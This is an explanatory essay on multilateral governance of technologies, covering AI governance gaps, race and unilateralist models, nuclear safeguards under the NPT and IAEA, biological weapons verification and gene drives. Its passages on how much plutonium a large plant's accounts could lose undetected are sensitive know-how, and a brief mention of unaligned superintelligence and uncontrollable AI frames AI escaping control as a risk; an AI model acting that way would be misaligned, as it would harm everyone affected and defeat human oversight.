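# Multilateral frameworks for deciding on advanced technologies and sharing their benefits

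## What is to be decided, and the gap in existing institutions

A multilateral framework is a treaty, organisation or standing process through which many states take decisions together. Since the nuclear age began about eighty years ago, states have set up or tried to set up such frameworks for many technologies, including nuclear energy, biological agents, chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, deep-seabed mining, genetically engineered organisms and, more recently, pandemic vaccines. Artificial intelligence is the newest candidate. Governments have issued declarations and principles on it with increasing frequency since 2023, largely in response to general-purpose systems such as ChatGPT. The most capable of these systems at any given time are called frontier AI.

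Some multilateral frameworks only publish a scientific report every few years, while others send inspectors into a country's facilities or collect payments. Arguments about whether the world needs a treaty on some technology tend to make little progress until someone specifies what the treaty would do and what it would cover.

### Three questions and four jobs

States can disagree about whether to develop a technology, how to develop it (under which tests, with what containment, and under whose control), and who benefits from it. They may agree on one of these questions but not the others. A government may approve of a vaccine's development and accept the safety rules, yet refuse to sign an agreement because its own population would be last to receive the vaccine. Bans on development usually cover only part of a technology. Restrictions on human cloning, for instance, leave most of genetics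 unaffected.

An institution can assess the science, set rules, verify that states and firms follow them, and distribute benefits as money, products, access or training. One body need not do all four. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change only assesses the science. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) verifies compliance, and the bargain behind it also included help with peaceful nuclear energy in exchange for guarantees against weapons.

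Some functions of international AI governance require much more of governments than others. The UN Secretary-General's High-level Advisory Body on AI, an expert group, ranks seven possible functions by "hardness" in its final report, *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024). Horizon-scanning and scientific consensus are at the soft end, and peer review, compliance and accountability are at the hard end. This order roughly reflects how much sovereignty a state gives up, since it gives up more by admitting an inspector than by reading a report.

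### When one actor decides for everyone

The plainest reason not to let each state or firm decide for itself is that the harm crosses borders and reaches people who had no vote in the decision. Homeland Security News Wire's *Who Is Accountable When AI Goes Global?* gives the example of cancer-detection algorithms that developers trained on data from rich countries and that misdiagnose patients across the Global South. The developers did not act in bad faith, but they were accountable to a different public.

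Races make this worse. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models a winner-takes-all contest to build artificial general intelligence, in which a failure would be catastrophic for everyone. Each racer decides whether to lead or follow by comparing the two payoffs. The harm from a catastrophe lowers both payoffs equally, because the follower also suffers if the leader fails, so the size of that harm doesn't affect the decision. A planner who cared about everyone's welfare, by contrast, would deploy only if the total expected gain outweighed the harm. In one variant of the model, a racer who thinks its own safety work is better than its rival's becomes more eager to go first as the potential harm grows.

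All this assumes that holding back cannot prevent the disaster. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) instead models states that choose between two policies, safety or race, and that may consider ruin worse than losing to a rival. A state's best response to a rival then depends on how much harm an unaligned superintelligence (AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly every domain) could do. Above some threshold of harm, a moratorium can be in a state's own interest. The paper sets the risk of catastrophe at 15%, based on surveys of researchers, but this estimate could easily be far off. The two models differ on whether an agreed pause would hold, which governments could in principle find out. This is a large part of why verification matters.

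Unilateral decisions can go wrong even when no one is selfish. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) gives the example of twenty nations that all want the common good and can each cool the planet by spraying sulphate aerosols. Nineteen study the idea and decide against it, but the twentieth estimates the benefits more favourably and goes ahead, changing the climate for everyone. The most optimistic estimate therefore determines the outcome, and the most optimistic of many estimates is probably too high. The paper calls this problem the unilateralist's curse.

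The mathematics is short. Suppose a project is in truth harmful, and each of N actors judges it with some random error, independently of the others. If each has a probability p of wrongly judging it beneficial, the probability that at least one goes ahead is

P = 1 − (1 − p)^N

Even if each actor judges carefully, the chance that at least one wrongly proceeds with a dangerous project grows with the number of actors. If ten actors each have an independent 5% chance of wrongly judging the project safe, the chance that all ten judge correctly is 0.95^10, or about 60%, so the chance that at least one proceeds is about 40%. With twenty actors, it is about 64%.

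National law does not solve this by itself. Bostrom and colleagues point out that if everyone defers to their own government, the countries become the unilateralists, and the project goes ahead wherever the law is most permissive. They offer three remedies. First, actors can pool their evidence. Second, they can require a higher estimated value before going ahead with a project. In one worked example, a naive actor would accept any estimate above zero, but the threshold rises to 0.54 times the typical error with two actors and to the full typical error with four. Third, they can let the group decide, for example by majority vote, which in simulations came close to what an all-knowing actor would achieve.

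Proponents of group decisions acknowledge a reasonable objection: much of what people now regard as progress came from mavericks whom a majority would have stopped, and it is not clear that universal conformity would have left the world better off. A forum post, *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, goes further, arguing that society already punishes dissent heavily and that where real caution is needed, as with weapons, the harms are widely understood and well-meaning loners are a minor factor. The last point seems right about states, whose motives are mostly not altruistic, and a race between them is probably the bigger worry. But the good record of mavericks is weak evidence about actions that nobody can undo. The case for group decisions is strongest for the small class of technologies that carry such irreversible risks, and fairly weak for the rest.

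### The price of asking everyone

A single pessimist can do damage by blocking an action, just as a single optimist can by taking one. Bostrom and colleagues treat this as the same problem in reverse, and cite vetoes in the UN Security Council and treaties that take effect only once every signatory has ratified them.

Many international bodies work by consensus, a rule under which a text passes only if no state formally objects. Suppose each of the 193 UN member states has an independent 1% chance of objecting. The text would then pass with probability 0.99^193, or about 14%. For even odds of passing, each state's chance of objecting would have to fall below about 0.4%. In a group of seven states, each with the same 1% chance of objecting, the text would pass about 93% of the time. This difference helps explain why governments that want quick decisions meet in small groups.

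Both calculations assume that governments decide independently. This is a simplification, because they read the same studies, follow the same allies and fear the same things. If all ten actors erred together or not at all, the chance that someone proceeds would fall from 40% to 5%. If all states objected together or not at all, the chance that a consensus text fails would fall from 86% to 1%. If governments relied on one shared assessment half the time and judged separately the other half, the figures would be about 23% and 43%. Voting in blocs has a similar effect. If the 193 states voted as twenty solid blocs, each with a 1% chance of objecting, a text would fail 18% of the time.

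When states' judgments are correlated, agreement is easier and lone action rarer, but voting loses most of its value. If ten independent judges are each wrong 5% of the time, the chance that six or more are wrong together is around three in a million. If the ten judges copy one another, it is still 5%. A commenter under *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* gives the example of a population in which nine-tenths take their view from one guru, so their majority is worth only one opinion. States that want good joint decisions therefore have a reason to fund separate scientific advice, even though it will make them disagree more.

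Real objections also depend on states' interests rather than chance. A state with a large industry at stake may be nearly certain to block a treaty, though negotiators can change the text or pay the state to win its agreement. The 86% figure shows how quickly small risks of refusal add up, but it is not a forecast for any particular treaty.

Any collective decision also requires settling who gets a vote. A vote among only those able to carry out a project leaves out everyone else it will affect, including those who could have developed it but stopped because they thought it was a bad idea. Bostrom and colleagues note that leaving out this last group biases the electorate towards enthusiasts, but they don't settle who should vote. The question matters especially for AI, because very few countries host the leading developers and a vote limited to those countries would exclude most of the world.

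### Too early, then too late

Even after states agree on who decides and by what rule, they still have to choose when to decide. In 1980 the technology policy researcher David Collingridge described the difficulty, now called the Collingridge dilemma, in a line quoted in Equitable Growth's *In-use and emerging technologies*: "When change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen". By the time the need is obvious, he argued, change has become slow and costly. His example was the car. In 1908 a government could easily have changed its design or use, but nobody could have predicted the air pollution. By the time everyone could see the pollution, whole economies depended on cars.

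*Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the *UCLA Law Review*, explains why a technology is hard to control by the time its effects are known. An early technology is still changing, and its effects appear only after firms have built it into products, sold it widely and made it part of daily life. Those same steps create owners, workers and customers who will fight a change.

*Collingridge and the dilemma of control* (Genus and Stirling, 2018) criticizes people for invoking the dilemma more often than they examine it. The dilemma fits technologies whose harm builds up gradually and visibly. If the feared harm is a single irreversible event, there is no later chance to learn and correct, so preventing it depends entirely on acting early with poor information. In either case, the sensible response is to prefer arrangements that states can tighten or loosen as evidence comes in.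 The historical cases offer a test of whether states manage to do so.

### The missing 118

For AI, the usual evidence that existing institutions fall short is a count in *Governing AI for Humanity*. The UN High-level Advisory Body on AI took seven international initiatives from outside the UN system and checked which countries had endorsed each one:

- the AI principles of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), 2019
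- the G20 AI principles, 2019
- the group that drafted the Council of Europe's AI convention, 2022–2024
- the ministerial declaration of the Global Partnership on AI, 2022
- the G7 ministers' statement, 2023
- the Bletchley Declaration from the first AI safety summit, 2023
- the Seoul Ministerial Declaration from the second, 2024

Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States were party to all seven. Of the 193 UN member states, 118 were party to none. Participation differed sharply by UN regional group.

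| Regional group | Members | Party to none | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Western European and Others | 29 | 0 | 0% |
| Eastern European | 23 | 1 | 4% |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | 33 | 25 | 76% |
| Asia and the Pacific | 54 | 44 | 81% |
| African | 54 | 48 | 89% |

According to slides for the UN High-level Advisory Body on AI's *Governing AI for Humanity*, nine of the 118 absent countries rank among the top 60 AI nations, so at least some of them have an AI sector.

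In this count, "party" means only that a government endorsed a text or sat in the drafting group, whereas in treaty law it means that the state is legally bound. The seven countries at the top are the G7, and because one of the seven initiatives is a G7 statement, no other country could have scored full marks. More importantly, the sample excludes UN instruments, in which the 118 countries did take part. These include a 2021 recommendation on AI ethics from UNESCO, the UN's education and science agency, and two General Assembly resolutions of 2024, the first of which passed unanimously. The count also leaves out regional initiatives and membership through the European Union or the African Union. It was made by a UN body arguing for a UN role, which had an interest in counting this way. Still, the result is too lopsided to be an artefact of the method. Western governments wrote most of the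 early texts on AI, and most African and Asian countries had no part in drafting them.

The countries that take part in the major AI initiatives set the agenda. The UN High-level Advisory Body on AI lists topics that these initiatives neglect and that matter to the regions left out, such as access to computing power and the use of AI in armed conflict. It found that none of the world's top 100 high-performance computing clusters was in a developing country. Demand for a say in these decisions has since grown. *At UN, developing nations call for bigger say in shaping AI future* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that 128 delegations raised AI in the General Assembly debate of September 2026, compared with five delegations four years earlier. In *What Non-Western Governments Said About AI at the UN*, Jahangir and Hendrix (2026) report that Pakistan backed calls to slow frontier AI but warned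 that "pacing must not become a new form of gatekeeping". Many governments will therefore see a rule about whether and how to develop AI as a decision about who gains from it.

The gap the advisory body describes has three parts: missing countries, coordination and implementation. On coordination, the body identified 27 UN-related instruments in particular fields that may apply to AI, 23 of which are binding but need interpretation. It found another 29 documents that deal specifically with AI, none of them binding. Implementation is part of the gap because compliance depends on goodwill.

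The body made seven recommendations. A scientific panel would carry out assessments. A policy dialogue and a standards exchange would help prepare for rules, while a capacity network, a fund and a data framework would mainly spread benefits. A small office in the UN Secretariat would coordinate the others. States have since set up the panel and the dialogue. The body deliberately proposed nothing for checking compliance.

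### The case against a new body

The UN High-level Advisory Body on AI declined to recommend an agency with powers to monitor, verify and enforce. During its consultations, it concluded that nobody had yet made the case for one and that member states had little interest in an expensive new organisation. Treaty obligations would have to come first, since inspectors would otherwise have no agreed rules to check compliance against.

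Others think much of the work needs no new institution. *Architecture Without an Architect?* (2026) argues that safety requirements and rules against bias can rest on existing product liability law and human rights norms, provided that someone makes them apply to AI. India has taken this approach domestically, supplementing its existing laws with non-binding guidelines. At the international level, *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) reviews the many proposals to copy the IAEA or another organisation and finds wide agreement that no single model fits. AI may instead be governed by a "regime complex", a set of overlapping bodies with none in charge.

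The argument from national law is the weaker of these, because it depends on enforcement that is often absent. Zawya's *Artificial intelligence (AI) is Advancing Faster Than Governments Can Protect People* summarises an index of 135 countries by the Global Center on AI Governance, which found evidence that active AI frameworks were being implemented in only 55% of cases, and in 45% in the Global South. The data end in September 2025, and countries may have caught up somewhat since. Even perfect enforcement would stop at the border, and a country cannot easily regulate a model that a foreign firm trains abroad.

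Existing and recent international bodies also leave gaps, though critics disagree about where. *Open Veins of Algorithmic Auditing* (2026) finds that none of the new AI institutions currently has a mandate to monitor systems already in use or to measure their effects on the populations they score. *Architecture Without an Architect?* is confident in existing law but points to a future gap, the absence of red lines against AI that humans could not control or contain. A new agency designed to fill one of these gaps would do little to fill the other.

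The remaining question is timing. The advisory body gave its answer of "not yet" in September 2024 and listed conditions for reconsidering, among them the prospect of uncontrollable AI systems and signs of emerging superintelligence. It also warned that responding only once the threat appears may be too late. Two years on, the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic were urging the Security Council to have governments manage the technology together, while The Straits Times reports that President Trump, whose country would have to be part of any such scheme, has dismissed AI risks as a "hoax". *Architecture Without an Architect?* argues that major change in global institutions takes a crisis. If so, states will probably not build the harder functions in time to prevent the first crisis. The useful preparation would then be a shared account of the science and a draft agreement ready for when governments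 want one, since neither needs everyone's consent.

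## Nuclear energy and biological weapons: one system with inspectors, one without

The first detailed plan for joint control of a powerful technology dates from March 1946, seven months after the atomic bombings of Hiroshima and Nagasaki. A US State Department committee had asked five consultants, including the physicist Robert Oppenheimer, how the world could keep countries from turning atomic energy into weapons. The consultants first tried to design an inspection system, but eventually rejected it as the main safeguard. *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946) concluded that inspectors could not provide security as long as national governments ran their own dangerous plants. Historians call it the Acheson-Lilienthal report, after the chairmen of the committee and the consultants' board.

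### An authority that would own the mines

The consultants objected on technical grounds that most of the steps towards building a power station were also steps towards building a bomb. Inspectors would therefore have to judge what a government intended to do with a plant that looked lawful. They would need to know the processes as well as the operators did, and they could not search for a factory that worked on a principle they had never heard of.

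The human objections weighed more. Barnard and colleagues cited an estimate that a single nationally run diffusion plant for enriching uranium would need 300 inspectors, who would have to question people as well as read instruments. Few good scientists would want a career of auditing and looking for bad faith. So many privileged foreigners would also cause constant friction, in the United States as much as anywhere else.

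The Acheson-Lilienthal Report proposed that an Atomic Development Authority under the United Nations own or lease every useful deposit of uranium and thorium and run the mines and refineries. The Authority would also build and operate all plants that made material fit for bombs, and it alone would do research on atomic explosives. Countries and companies would keep most other research, the production of medical and industrial isotopes and, in time, many power reactors. They would need a licence for this work and would lease their fuel from the Authority in a "denatured" form that was meant to be hard to use in a weapon. The Authority would spread its plants and stockpiles around the world so that no country could gain a decisive lead by seizing those on its own territory.

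This would have made inspection much simpler. If only the Authority may mine uranium, any other uranium mine is a warning in itself, and inspectors can find a forbidden mine far more easily than they can detect diversion from a lawful one. The scheme also depended on uranium being the only natural material that can sustain a chain reaction. Barnard and colleagues noted that if atomic energy could come from clay or iron, protection would be vastly more difficult.

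### Punishment without a veto

According to Los Alamos National Laboratory, President Truman chose Bernard Baruch, an elder statesman he trusted to defend American interests, to present the plan. *The Baruch Plan* (Baruch, 1946), his speech to the UN Atomic Energy Commission on 14 June, kept most of the Authority's powers and added penalties. Countries would face guaranteed punishment for offences ranging from holding an atomic bomb to obstructing the Authority's staff.

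Under the UN Charter, the Security Council can punish a state only if none of its five permanent members objects. Baruch did not want this veto to protect anyone who broke the atomic agreement. He argued that there might be little time to act, because a government that seized one of the Authority's plants might have a bomb within twelve months, or sooner if it had prepared in secret. The United States would stop making bombs and dispose of its existing ones only once the controls were working.

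Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order. Smith (1946), the US ambassador in Moscow, reported by telegram that the Soviet text would ban the production and use of atomic weapons and require existing stocks to be destroyed. Baruch's plan would have required the Soviet Union to open its territory and hand over its uranium while the Americans still had bombs, whereas Gromyko's would have required the Americans to destroy their bombs before anything was in place to stop someone else from building them. The United States had also sent most of its army home and, according to OSTI's *International Control*, a US Energy Department history, saw the bomb as its counterweight to Soviet troops in Europe.

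The veto clause drew criticism from the start. Time's *Faces to the Sun* reported that delegates privately called it "unrealistic". In December the commission adopted its report, including the veto ban, by ten votes to none. The Soviet Union and Poland abstained, according to a newspaper account from that day reproduced in Columbia Journalism School's *1946*, and Gromyko repeated his objection that removing the veto violated the Charter. The plan then needed the approval of the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto, and by early 1947 it had failed.

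A softer clause would probably not have saved the Baruch Plan. Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* draws on papers from Stalin's archive that show Moscow making some concessions. In October 1946 a Soviet scientific adviser warned that his country seemed to oppose verification altogether, and in November Stalin approved a proposal for permanent inspection bodies. But these would have operated within the Security Council's system, where the Soviet Union had a veto. Moscow later agreed that the ban and the controls might start at the same time, according to a parliamentary paper in the National Library of New Zealand. But in August 1945 Stalin had ordered a crash programme to build a bomb, and Gromyko said forty years later that he was certain Stalin would neither have given it up nor expected Truman to do so.

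With this clause, Baruch also promised enforcement that no voting rule can guarantee. Voting to punish a great power that has atomic bombs is close to voting for war with it, and abolishing the veto doesn't make that war easier to fight.

### The bargain that replaced joint ownership

The Soviet Union tested a bomb in 1949 and Britain followed in 1952. By then joint ownership was no longer achievable, and in a speech to the UN in December 1953 President Eisenhower proposed a more modest plan for an agency that would spread the peaceful uses of atomic energy and check that nobody diverted them to weapons. The agency, the IAEA, opened in 1957. Governments and companies kept their mines and reactors, so the result was roughly the arrangement the consultants of 1946 had warned against, with inspectors watching nationally owned plants.

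The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) greatly expanded the inspectors' work. It has been in force since 1970 and, according to the United Nations' *Eleventh NPT Review Conference* (2026), has 191 parties. The treaty recognises as nuclear-weapon states the five countries that had exploded a nuclear device before 1967: the United States, the Soviet Union (now Russia), Britain, France and China. All other parties promise never to acquire nuclear weapons and accept IAEA safeguards, the agency's system of accounting and inspection, on all their nuclear material.

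In return, Article IV affirms the right of all parties to peaceful nuclear technology and commits parties that can help others with it to do so. Article VI commits all parties, including the five nuclear-weapon states, to negotiate in good faith towards nuclear disarmament, but sets no deadline. Article X lets a party leave on three months' notice if it judges that extraordinary events have put its supreme interests at risk.

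A Board of 35 countries runs the IAEA between the annual meetings of all its members. The outgoing Board designates 13 of them, mostly countries with advanced nuclear industries, and the full membership elects the other 22, with seats set aside for each region. Every country on the Board has one vote and none has a veto. Most decisions need a simple majority, while the budget and a few other matters need two-thirds. If the Board finds that a country has broken its safeguards agreement, it reports the case to the Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can veto action. The Board reported Syria in 2011, for example, and the Council took no action.

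The two halves of the bargain are also funded differently. Inspections are funded mainly from the regular budget, to which every member must contribute. Technical cooperation, such as radiotherapy equipment, crop research and training in reactor safety, relies on a separate fund of voluntary contributions. The agency suggests a share for each country but cannot make it pay. Developing countries have complained for decades that inspection is treated as an obligation and assistance as a donation, which is accurate as a description of the funding rules.

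### Counting plutonium

Safeguards begin with bookkeeping. At regular intervals, usually once a year, the operator of a plant measures all the nuclear material on site, and inspectors check the result against the records. The IAEA's safeguards glossary gives the sum that follows, which in plain words is:

material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

A plant that separates plutonium from spent reactor fuel might start the year with 500 kg of plutonium, receive 8,000 kg, ship 7,900 kg and measure 570 kg at the end. By its records, it should have 600 kg, so 30 kg is missing. That is nearly four times the IAEA's "significant quantity" of plutonium, 8 kg, which is the amount at which the agency cannot rule out that someone could make a bomb.

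A shortfall in a plant's nuclear material accounts may be only measurement error. Inspectors can count sealed fuel assemblies in a store, so none should be missing, but every measurement of liquids and powders in a processing plant has an error. When a plutonium reprocessing plant balances its material accounts, the IAEA expects a standard deviation of 1% of the material handled. For 8,000 kg that is 80 kg, ten times the significant quantity, so a shortfall of 30 kg is well within the expected measurement error.

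Inspectors therefore need a threshold. If they accept a false alarm in 5% of honest years, they must set it at 1.645 standard deviations, or about 132 kg. For a 95% chance of setting off that alarm, the true loss would have to be twice as large:

3.29 × 80 kg ≈ 263 kg

This is about 33 significant quantities. Lyman's *Can Nuclear Fuel Production in Iran And Elsewhere Be Safeguarded Against Diversion?* (2005) cites a similar estimate of 246 kg, which the physicist Marvin Miller made in 1990 for Japan's planned Rokkasho plant. By the same arithmetic, material accounting gives little protection against a modest theft, because taking exactly 8 kg over the year would raise the chance of an alarm only from 5% to about 6%.

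Balancing the material accounts more often helps. If balances were monthly and their errors independent, each month's standard deviation would be about 7 kg, and inspectors would probably notice the loss of 22 kg. But that is still almost three significant quantities, some errors repeat from month to month, and a thief can take small amounts over time. An older study published by the NRC, the US nuclear regulator, found that design changes would let inspectors meet their goals at a plant handling 1,500 kg a year, even against slow theft. Plants handling 8,000 to 10,000 kg a year would need additional measures.

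Real plants have had worse problems than the formula suggests. At a fuel factory in Tokai, Japan, plutonium powder stuck to the equipment, and by 1994 the shortfall had grown to about 69 kg. The operator refused to cut open its gloveboxes for a proper measurement until an American campaign group made the matter public. It then spent $100 million on the clean-up and got the figure below 10 kg two years later. At Sellafield in England, a broken pipe leaked solution containing some 190 kg of plutonium, and nobody noticed for about eight months. The plant's accountants spotted the problem before its safety instruments did. Lyman, a critic of plutonium fuel at the Union of Concerned Scientists, objects that it took so long to rule out theft in both cases, though he doesn't claim that any occurred.

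Because the accounts are this imprecise, inspectors also use seals and cameras. A seal shows whether anyone has opened a container, and a camera shows whether anyone has moved it, so inspectors need not measure the contents again at every visit. Seals and cameras also make several tricks listed in the IAEA's glossary harder, such as borrowing material from another plant on inspection day or replacing real fuel with dummies. By the agency's estimates, a prepared state could turn pure plutonium compounds into metal bomb parts in one to three weeks, while the standard goal has been to detect a diversion of such material within a month.

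None of this helps at a site that inspectors don't know about. Before the 1991 Gulf War, the IAEA regularly inspected Iraq's declared material but missed a large secret weapons programme, part of it at the same nuclear complex as the declared material. In response, the Board approved the Additional Protocol in 1997. A country that accepts the protocol must report on much more of its nuclear industry, from uranium mines to centrifuge manufacture, and let inspectors visit more places at short notice and take dust samples.

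More than 140 countries now have such a protocol in force, but it is voluntary. According to Hiroshima for Peace figures for the early 2020s, the IAEA could conclude that all nuclear material was in peaceful use for 72 of 177 countries, or about four in ten. For another 60 with the protocol, it was still checking for hidden activities, and for the 45 without one, it could vouch only for what they had declared. According to Lyman, the agency's own head of safeguards conceded that even with the protocol, inspectors could not be sure of finding every secret site.

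### Who stopped, who cheated, who left

South Africa built six nuclear bombs, dismantled them and joined the NPT in 1991. Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine gave up the Soviet weapons left on their territory. Argentina and Brazil ended programmes that could have led to a bomb and now inspect each other, and Libya surrendered its secret centrifuge equipment in 2003. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s, but only nine have them today.

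It is hard to say how much of this the NPT achieved. American alliances gave Germany, Japan and South Korea a reason not to build nuclear weapons, and the countries that gave up weapons programmes mostly did so when their governments or their enemies changed. The treaty gave those countries a recognised way to prove that they had stopped. That is probably better evidence of its value than the failure of Kennedy's forecast, since nobody can know whether the forecast would have come true without the treaty.

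Iraq, Libya and Syria broke their safeguards agreements in secret. Inspection worked in North Korea, where IAEA chemists found in 1992 that plutonium samples did not match the country's declaration, but the rest of the system failed to stop its weapons program. After years of negotiation, North Korea announced its withdrawal from the NPT in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined the treaty, and all three have nuclear weapons.

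The Board's decision on Iran shows both the usefulness and the limits of majority voting. On 12 June 2025, the Board found Iran in breach of its safeguards obligations by 19 votes to 3, with 11 abstentions. A body that required consensus could not have adopted that finding. Israel attacked Iranian nuclear sites the next day, the United States soon joined the attacks, and Iran suspended its cooperation with the inspectors.

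### Unequal by design

The oldest complaint against the NPT is that it permanently divides countries into two classes, and inspections show this difference. The five recognised weapon states accept safeguards only at selected facilities that they offer, and they may withdraw material, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024*. India, Israel and Pakistan, which stayed outside the treaty, have inspections only of particular items and sites. Countries that joined as non-weapon states and comply with the treaty accept safeguards on all their nuclear material.

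Defenders of the Non-Proliferation Treaty reply that countries without nuclear weapons benefit most from this security, because each of them gains when its neighbours don't arm. They also point out that the world's stock of warheads has fallen from about 70,000 in the mid-1980s to about 12,000. The first point is a good one, and the treaty has done far more to prevent new arsenals than to remove old ones. The fall in warheads is weaker evidence for the treaty, since most of the cuts came from American and Soviet or Russian decisions around the end of the Cold War. The last treaty limiting those two arsenals, New START, expired in February 2026.

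The argument returned at the NPT Review Conference in New York, which ended on 22 May 2026 without an agreed document, as the 2015 and 2022 conferences had. *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (Flatoff and Kimball, 2026) attributes the deadlock largely to one sentence in the draft: "Iran can never seek, develop or acquire any nuclear weapons". American diplomats insisted on keeping it. Iran refused, and objected that the draft no longer included a condemnation of the attacks on its safeguarded sites. The conference president, Do Hung Viet of Vietnam, never put the text forward for adoption because he knew it would fail. Russia, China and Iran also blocked his attempt at a procedural agreement on improving future reviews, according to Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026).

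The search for consensus had already shortened the draft from 13 pages to eight. It lost paragraphs on North Korea's weapons and on the safety of Ukraine's Zaporizhzhia nuclear plant, apparently to satisfy Russia. The five weapon states, which agreed on little else, worked together to remove specific disarmament commitments. Viet called a third failure "disastrous for this regime".

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) remains in force, and inspections never depended on its review conference, because the IAEA inspects under separate agreements with each country. *Cracks in the Foundation of the NPT* (Kimball, 2026) finds that countries still support the treaty in words but do little to carry it out, and the next conference is not until 2031. If the weapon states keep treating Article VI as optional, other countries will gradually have less reason to accept new inspections, which they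 can lawfully refuse.

### Biological weapons: a ban on purposes

The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC), which opened for signature in 1972 and took effect in 1975, was the first treaty to ban an entire class of weapons. It has no inspectors. It also has no recognised weapon states, so nobody can accuse it of creating two classes of states.

Article I of the Biological Weapons Convention bans parties from ever developing, producing, stockpiling or acquiring biological agents or toxins of types and in quantities that have no peaceful justification, or equipment designed to deliver them as weapons. The ban depends on purpose, so a laboratory may grow anthrax to test a vaccine but not to spray it over a city. This wording covers even organisms that nobody could have made in 1972, but it is hard for an inspector to apply because quantity and equipment are only clues to intent.

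The drafters accepted a treaty they could not verify, partly because they saw little military value in biological weapons. President Nixon had renounced them in 1969, and Western military planners considered them unreliable compared with nuclear bombs. The convention therefore relies on consultation among the parties and, if that fails, a complaint to the Security Council. Russia made the first such complaint in 2022, when it accused the United States of running a biological weapons programme in Ukraine. Only Russia and China voted for an investigation. The convention has a permanent staff of a few people in Geneva.

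The Soviet Union was one of the three governments that kept the official copies of the treaty, which banned biological weapons. After signing the treaty, it built the largest biological weapons programme in history and kept the work secret for almost two decades. Much of that work took place in Biopreparat, a nominally civilian network of institutes, and the whole programme employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people, which Soviet officials blamed on contaminated meat. Western governments learned the scale of the programme only from defectors, beginning in 1989, and President Yeltsin acknowledged it in 1992.

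### Can anyone verify biology?

The Soviet case persuaded many governments that the convention needed checks. From 1995 to 2001, negotiators worked on a protocol that would have required countries to declare their biodefence programmes and high-security laboratories, receive visits, and face an investigation if another party accused them. The United States rejected the draft in July 2001, and the talks collapsed later that year. American officials argued that the protocol would not catch a determined cheat and would expose biodefence work and company secrets.

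The case against verification rests on differences between biology and nuclear physics. Bacteria multiply, so a vial can become enough material for a weapon within days or weeks, and there is no threshold for a dangerous amount like the 8 kg used for plutonium. Breweries and vaccine makers use the same kinds of fermenters as a weapons programme would, and a laboratory making weapons can sterilise its tanks before inspectors arrive. Many dangerous pathogens also occur in nature, which is close to the situation Barnard and colleagues were glad to avoid in 1946, where the raw material is as common as clay.

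Supporters of verification answer that it need not catch everything. A programme built for war needs staff, tests, munitions, storage, and a cover story that is consistent across all of them, and inspectors make that story harder to maintain. Their best evidence comes from Iraq in 1995, where UN inspectors compared the country's imports of growth medium, the food for bacterial cultures, with what its hospitals could have used. When confronted with a gap of many tonnes, Iraq admitted that it had run an offensive biological programme. The inspectors had applied material accounting to biology, and it worked because the surplus was enormous.

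The Security Council gave those inspectors exceptional powers over a defeated country, and no government would volunteer for the same treatment. Iraq's programme was also large, and a small team making one dangerous pathogen would leave far fewer traces. On this evidence, routine inspection could probably have made another Biopreparat much harder to hide, but it would do little against a single laboratory. Verification can be useful without being perfect. Rejecting it for being imperfect would also have meant rejecting nuclear safeguards, whose material accounts cannot reliably detect the loss of 8 kg at a large plant.

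The convention's parties returned to verification at their review conference in December 2022. They set up a working group whose mandate includes compliance and verification, scientific advances, and international cooperation. The United States welcomed the group in a statement reproduced in EIN Presswire's *The Ninth Biological Weapons Convention Review Conference*, although the agreed text did not include all the US proposals.

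In September 2025 President Trump went further and told the UN General Assembly that his government would lead an effort to enforce the convention with an AI verification system that everyone could trust. He did not explain what the system would check. Software could compare a country's declarations with its scientific papers, equipment purchases and satellite images, and flag inconsistencies. Governments would still have to supply much of the data and agree on who trains and runs the system. Inspectors would also need the right to enter buildings the system flagged, a right the 2001 protocol would have created.

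The working group has moved slowly. In December 2024 it failed to agree even on two less contentious ideas, a body for scientific advice and a mechanism to help poorer members. It had hoped to finish by the end of 2025 but had not agreed on a verification measure by then. Under its mandate, it can continue until the next review conference, due by the end of 2027, where a single government can again block the result.

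## Gene drives: decisions by consensus under the Convention on Biological Diversity

The Convention on Biological Diversity, a 1992 treaty on protecting nature and sharing the benefits of using it, has 196 parties. Its conference of the parties normally meets every two years and, like the biological weapons talks, works by consensus. The parties never agreed on a majority rule for matters of substance, and the passage on it in their rules of procedure has stayed in square brackets for three decades. Heinrich-Böll-Stiftung's *CBD-COP17* (2026) describes the end of the latest meeting, where the president put forward compromise texts, heard no objections and adopted them to applause. Since the mid-2010s, governments have argued in this forum about gene drives, which spread an engineered gene through a wild species.

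### How a drive spreads

Animals that reproduce sexually carry two copies of most genes and pass one, at random, to each offspring. If an animal has one copy of a new gene, about half its offspring will inherit it. A gene drive raises that share to nearly all. In the most common design, the inserted DNA includes the gene-editing tool CRISPR. In the cells that give rise to eggs and sperm, CRISPR cuts the matching spot on the other chromosome, and the cell repairs the cut by copying the drive into it, so both chromosomes then carry the drive.

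Let p be the drive's share of all copies of the gene in a population, and let d be the chance that an animal with one drive copy passes it on. If animals mate at random, generations don't overlap, and the drive neither harms nor helps its carriers, the share in the next generation is

p′ = p² + 2p(1 − p)d

Under ordinary inheritance, d is 0.5 and the formula reduces to p′ = p, so a rare gene stays rare. If d is 0.95, a drive that starts at 1% spreads through nearly the whole population in ten generations, or about a year for malaria mosquitoes.

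| Generation | Ordinary gene | Gene drive |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 1% |
| 2 | 1% | 4% |
| 4 | 1% | 12% |
| 6 | 1% | 37% |
| 8 | 1% | 80% |
| 10 | 1% | 99% |

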